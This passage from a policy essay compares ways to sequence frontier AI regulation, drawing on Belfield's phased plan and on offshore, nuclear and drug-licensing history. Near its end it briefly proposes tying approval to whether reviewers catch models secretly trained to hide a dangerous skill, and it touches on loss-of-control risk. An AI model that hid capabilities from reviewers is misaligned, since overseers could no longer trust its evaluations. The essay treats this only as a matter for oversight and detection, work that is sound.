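Supporters of early approval argue that some harm can't be undone. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a crude review would prevent 30 percent of such catastrophes. Suppose the review would also wrongly delay 10 of the 20 safe models that companies submit each year, at a cost of $50 million per delay, or $500 million in total. It would still be worth having if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it were above about 1 in 6,000. *Certified Safe* adds that approval can push companies to develop new safety techniques, while liability gives them little reason to go beyond industry standards.

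*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) rejects early licensing. It argues that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries, so restricting it in democracies might not make catastrophe less likely. Delay might also lead to deaths if AI could have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. The paper adds that governments are bad at predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992 that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. It also warns that regulations are hard to change once in place.

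These objections weaken the calculation, but they don't show that a government should have no power to stop a release while it asks questions. Large possible benefits are a reason to keep reviews short, and the difficulty of prediction is a reason to avoid fixed technical rules.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a plan that builds up to approval gradually. He calls its four parts phases, but each can start now and become stricter independently of the others.

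| | At first | Later | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Company tells the government about a planned run | Risk assessment, such as a safety case | Permission needed to start |
| Security | Company reports its protections | Stricter, more detailed requirements | Help from intelligence agencies |
| Data centres | Companies report large sites and large foreign jobs | Anonymised reports on how much the chips are working | Inspections |
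| Release | Company shares its own test results | Independent tests | Permission needed to release |

An auditor could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an unreported run. Companies that refused to take part wouldn't get enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

The plan assumes that computing power continues to drive progress. Belfield says the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training over many small sites. If algorithms keep getting more efficient, controls on large data centres will miss a growing number of dangerous models, though pre-release tests would still be useful.

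Belfield would tighten the rules as models become more dangerous, whereas Carpenter and Ezell would move to approval once the science and enforcement are ready. If danger grows faster than knowledge, as it may for loss of control, Belfield's plan would require preapproval before anyone has good tests, while Carpenter and Ezell's could leave a government without a veto over very dangerous models.

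### Building the regulator first

Whichever mechanism comes first will need competent people to run it. Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation might then become necessary, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry it out. An agency can't acquire the necessary skills in a few months, so it has to start now.

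The discussion draft Bullock reviewed would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and made it partly a regulator. That would pay for more than 300 specialists at $300,000 each, about nine times the number in the European AI Office's evaluation unit. He admits that the Commerce Secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, so the centre might do little at first. Bullock would still set it up because a later administration could use it.

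With Winter, he goes further, arguing that governments should spend almost without limit on expertise and information while avoiding rules that slow innovation. This is good advice under almost any of the rival sequences. A safety case, for example, needs someone with the expertise to assess it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, calling it a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

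But building capacity doesn't settle when to use it. Winter and Bullock would regulate if it became clear that a risk was intolerable. A series of smaller cyberattacks could make that clear before a large one, but the first clear sign of the risk from an engineered pathogen might be the pandemic itself.

### Piper Alpha

Older industries offer some evidence on timing. Before 1988, British offshore platforms had to follow detailed safety regulations, and Department of Energy officials inspected them. On 6 July that year, the night crew on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and pipelines from other platforms fed the fire.

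Understanding this required no new science, since engineers already knew the hazards of gas and had methods for estimating the chance of a fire. A 1987 internal report had warned the operator, Occidental, that a large gas fire could destroy the platform's structure within minutes. Inspectors who visited in June 1988 had missed the weaknesses in how crews handed over work.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. He found many existing regulations out of date because they imposed solutions instead of setting objectives. He recommended that operators write a safety case for each platform and that responsibility pass to the Health and Safety Executive, a more independent and expert regulator. He also kept some specific regulations. The field was very mature by frontier AI's standards when it adopted safety cases,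 and its main problem was that companies and officials weren't acting on existing knowledge.

Safety cases probably made British offshore platforms safer, but nobody can say by how much. No British platform has had a disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since the safety case rules took effect in 1993, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked. If such disasters had happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 19 percent chance of 33 years without one even if nothing had improved. Serious gas and oil leaks did fall substantially, but the national database of leaks began only in 1992, so there is no good earlier baseline. Other changes may also have reduced the risk. A simple prescriptive rule in 1989 had already required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, which had fed the Piper Alpha fire. Companies also spent about £1 billion on safety after the disaster, and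 started much of that work before the Cullen inquiry reported.

Safety cases have failed badly. In 2006 a fuel leak started a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because earlier ones caused no disaster.

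### Nuclear power and medicines

Nuclear power needed government approval almost from the start. The 1954 American law that let private companies own reactors also required them to get a licence. Britain passed its licensing law in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale military reactor and before its first commercial power station opened. At first, American reviewers judged each design with few written standards, and general design criteria became final only in 1971. The first full estimate of accident probabilities followed in 1975. Britain began formally using safety cases in 1965.

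Licensing therefore came before detailed rules, reliable risk estimates and any useful loss record. But governments had built the first reactors themselves, so officials knew at least as much as the companies did, which is not true of any AI regulator. Early reviewers also focused too narrowly on large pipe breaks, whereas the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor faults and confused operators. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important risks.

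Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell sharply after 1979. The regulator tightened its rules, but the industry also set up its own inspection body, and operators gained experience and better training, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to licensing. Strict regulation may also have done harm. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation kept nuclear power expensive and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Their estimate depends on how much cheaper reactors would have been without the excessive regulation.

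American regulation of medicines followed almost the same sequence that supporters of transparency propose. A 1906 law mainly required honest labels. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing it for safety, though a simple animal test would have revealed the danger. The product killed more than 100 people. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the product only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

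From 1938, companies had to show the FDA safety evidence before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for more evidence, at one point because of reports of nerve damage. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which had not been the original concern. It harmed thousands of children abroad. It also harmed some American children, largely because the company had given doctors samples before approval, which the law barely controlled.

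Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is the best historical support for requiring approval while a risk is still poorly understood. She had no test for the drug's real hazard and didn't need one, because she could refuse an application with poor evidence. But patients still received samples of the unapproved drug, and a licence for the public release of an AI model would similarly leave a company's internal use of it mostly uncontrolled.

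In 1962, Congress began requiring explicit approval and proof of effectiveness for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had more than halved, with little sign that their quality had improved. Others later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, which had looser rules, though the decline was smaller. The law therefore probably explains only part of the US decline.

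Governments tightened the rules for offshore platforms and medicines after people had died, but they licensed nuclear power almost from the start. Offshore safety cases were introduced when the engineering was already mature, while nuclear licensing and drug review began before much of the science was developed. None of these examples involved a harm that could prevent a society from learning from it, so they may understate the value of acting early.

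### Different steps for different risks

Lawmakers can place different frontier AI risks at different stages. For cyber risk, officials already know enough about attacks to review a safety case with some competence. The hypothetical developer could submit its filter tests, and reviewers could hire another team to check whether 180 hours was typical. Liability can also help when the developer can afford to pay for the damage from an attack.

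Loss records for biological risk would exist only after people had died. Governments could instead use what they already know about pathogens to require minimum safeguards, and could refuse a release when the evidence is poor, as Kelsey did. Many refusals would be mistaken, because exam results only weakly predict how much a model helps with laboratory work. Each refusal should therefore last only a short time, and the government should tell the company what evidence would change the decision.

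For loss of control, a regulator's approval would mostly reflect its reviewers' opinions. Independent investigations and compulsory reporting of near misses would add more knowledge. Developers could also start writing safety cases for outsiders to criticize, without getting legal protection for them. A government should still be able to stop a particular model after an alarming incident, and a court should quickly review that decision.

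Moving to the next step shouldn't depend on a disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that government set binding standards of adequacy on a fixed cycle and eventually assign one accredited verifier to each kind of risk. A fixed cycle makes officials reconsider the rules even in a year without incidents. Legislators could also write the test for moving on into law. For example, once reviewers had caught at least 16 of 20 models that researchers had secretly trained to hide a dangerous skill, approval would depend on a full review of the safety case. Until then, the regulator would have only a temporary power to stop a release.
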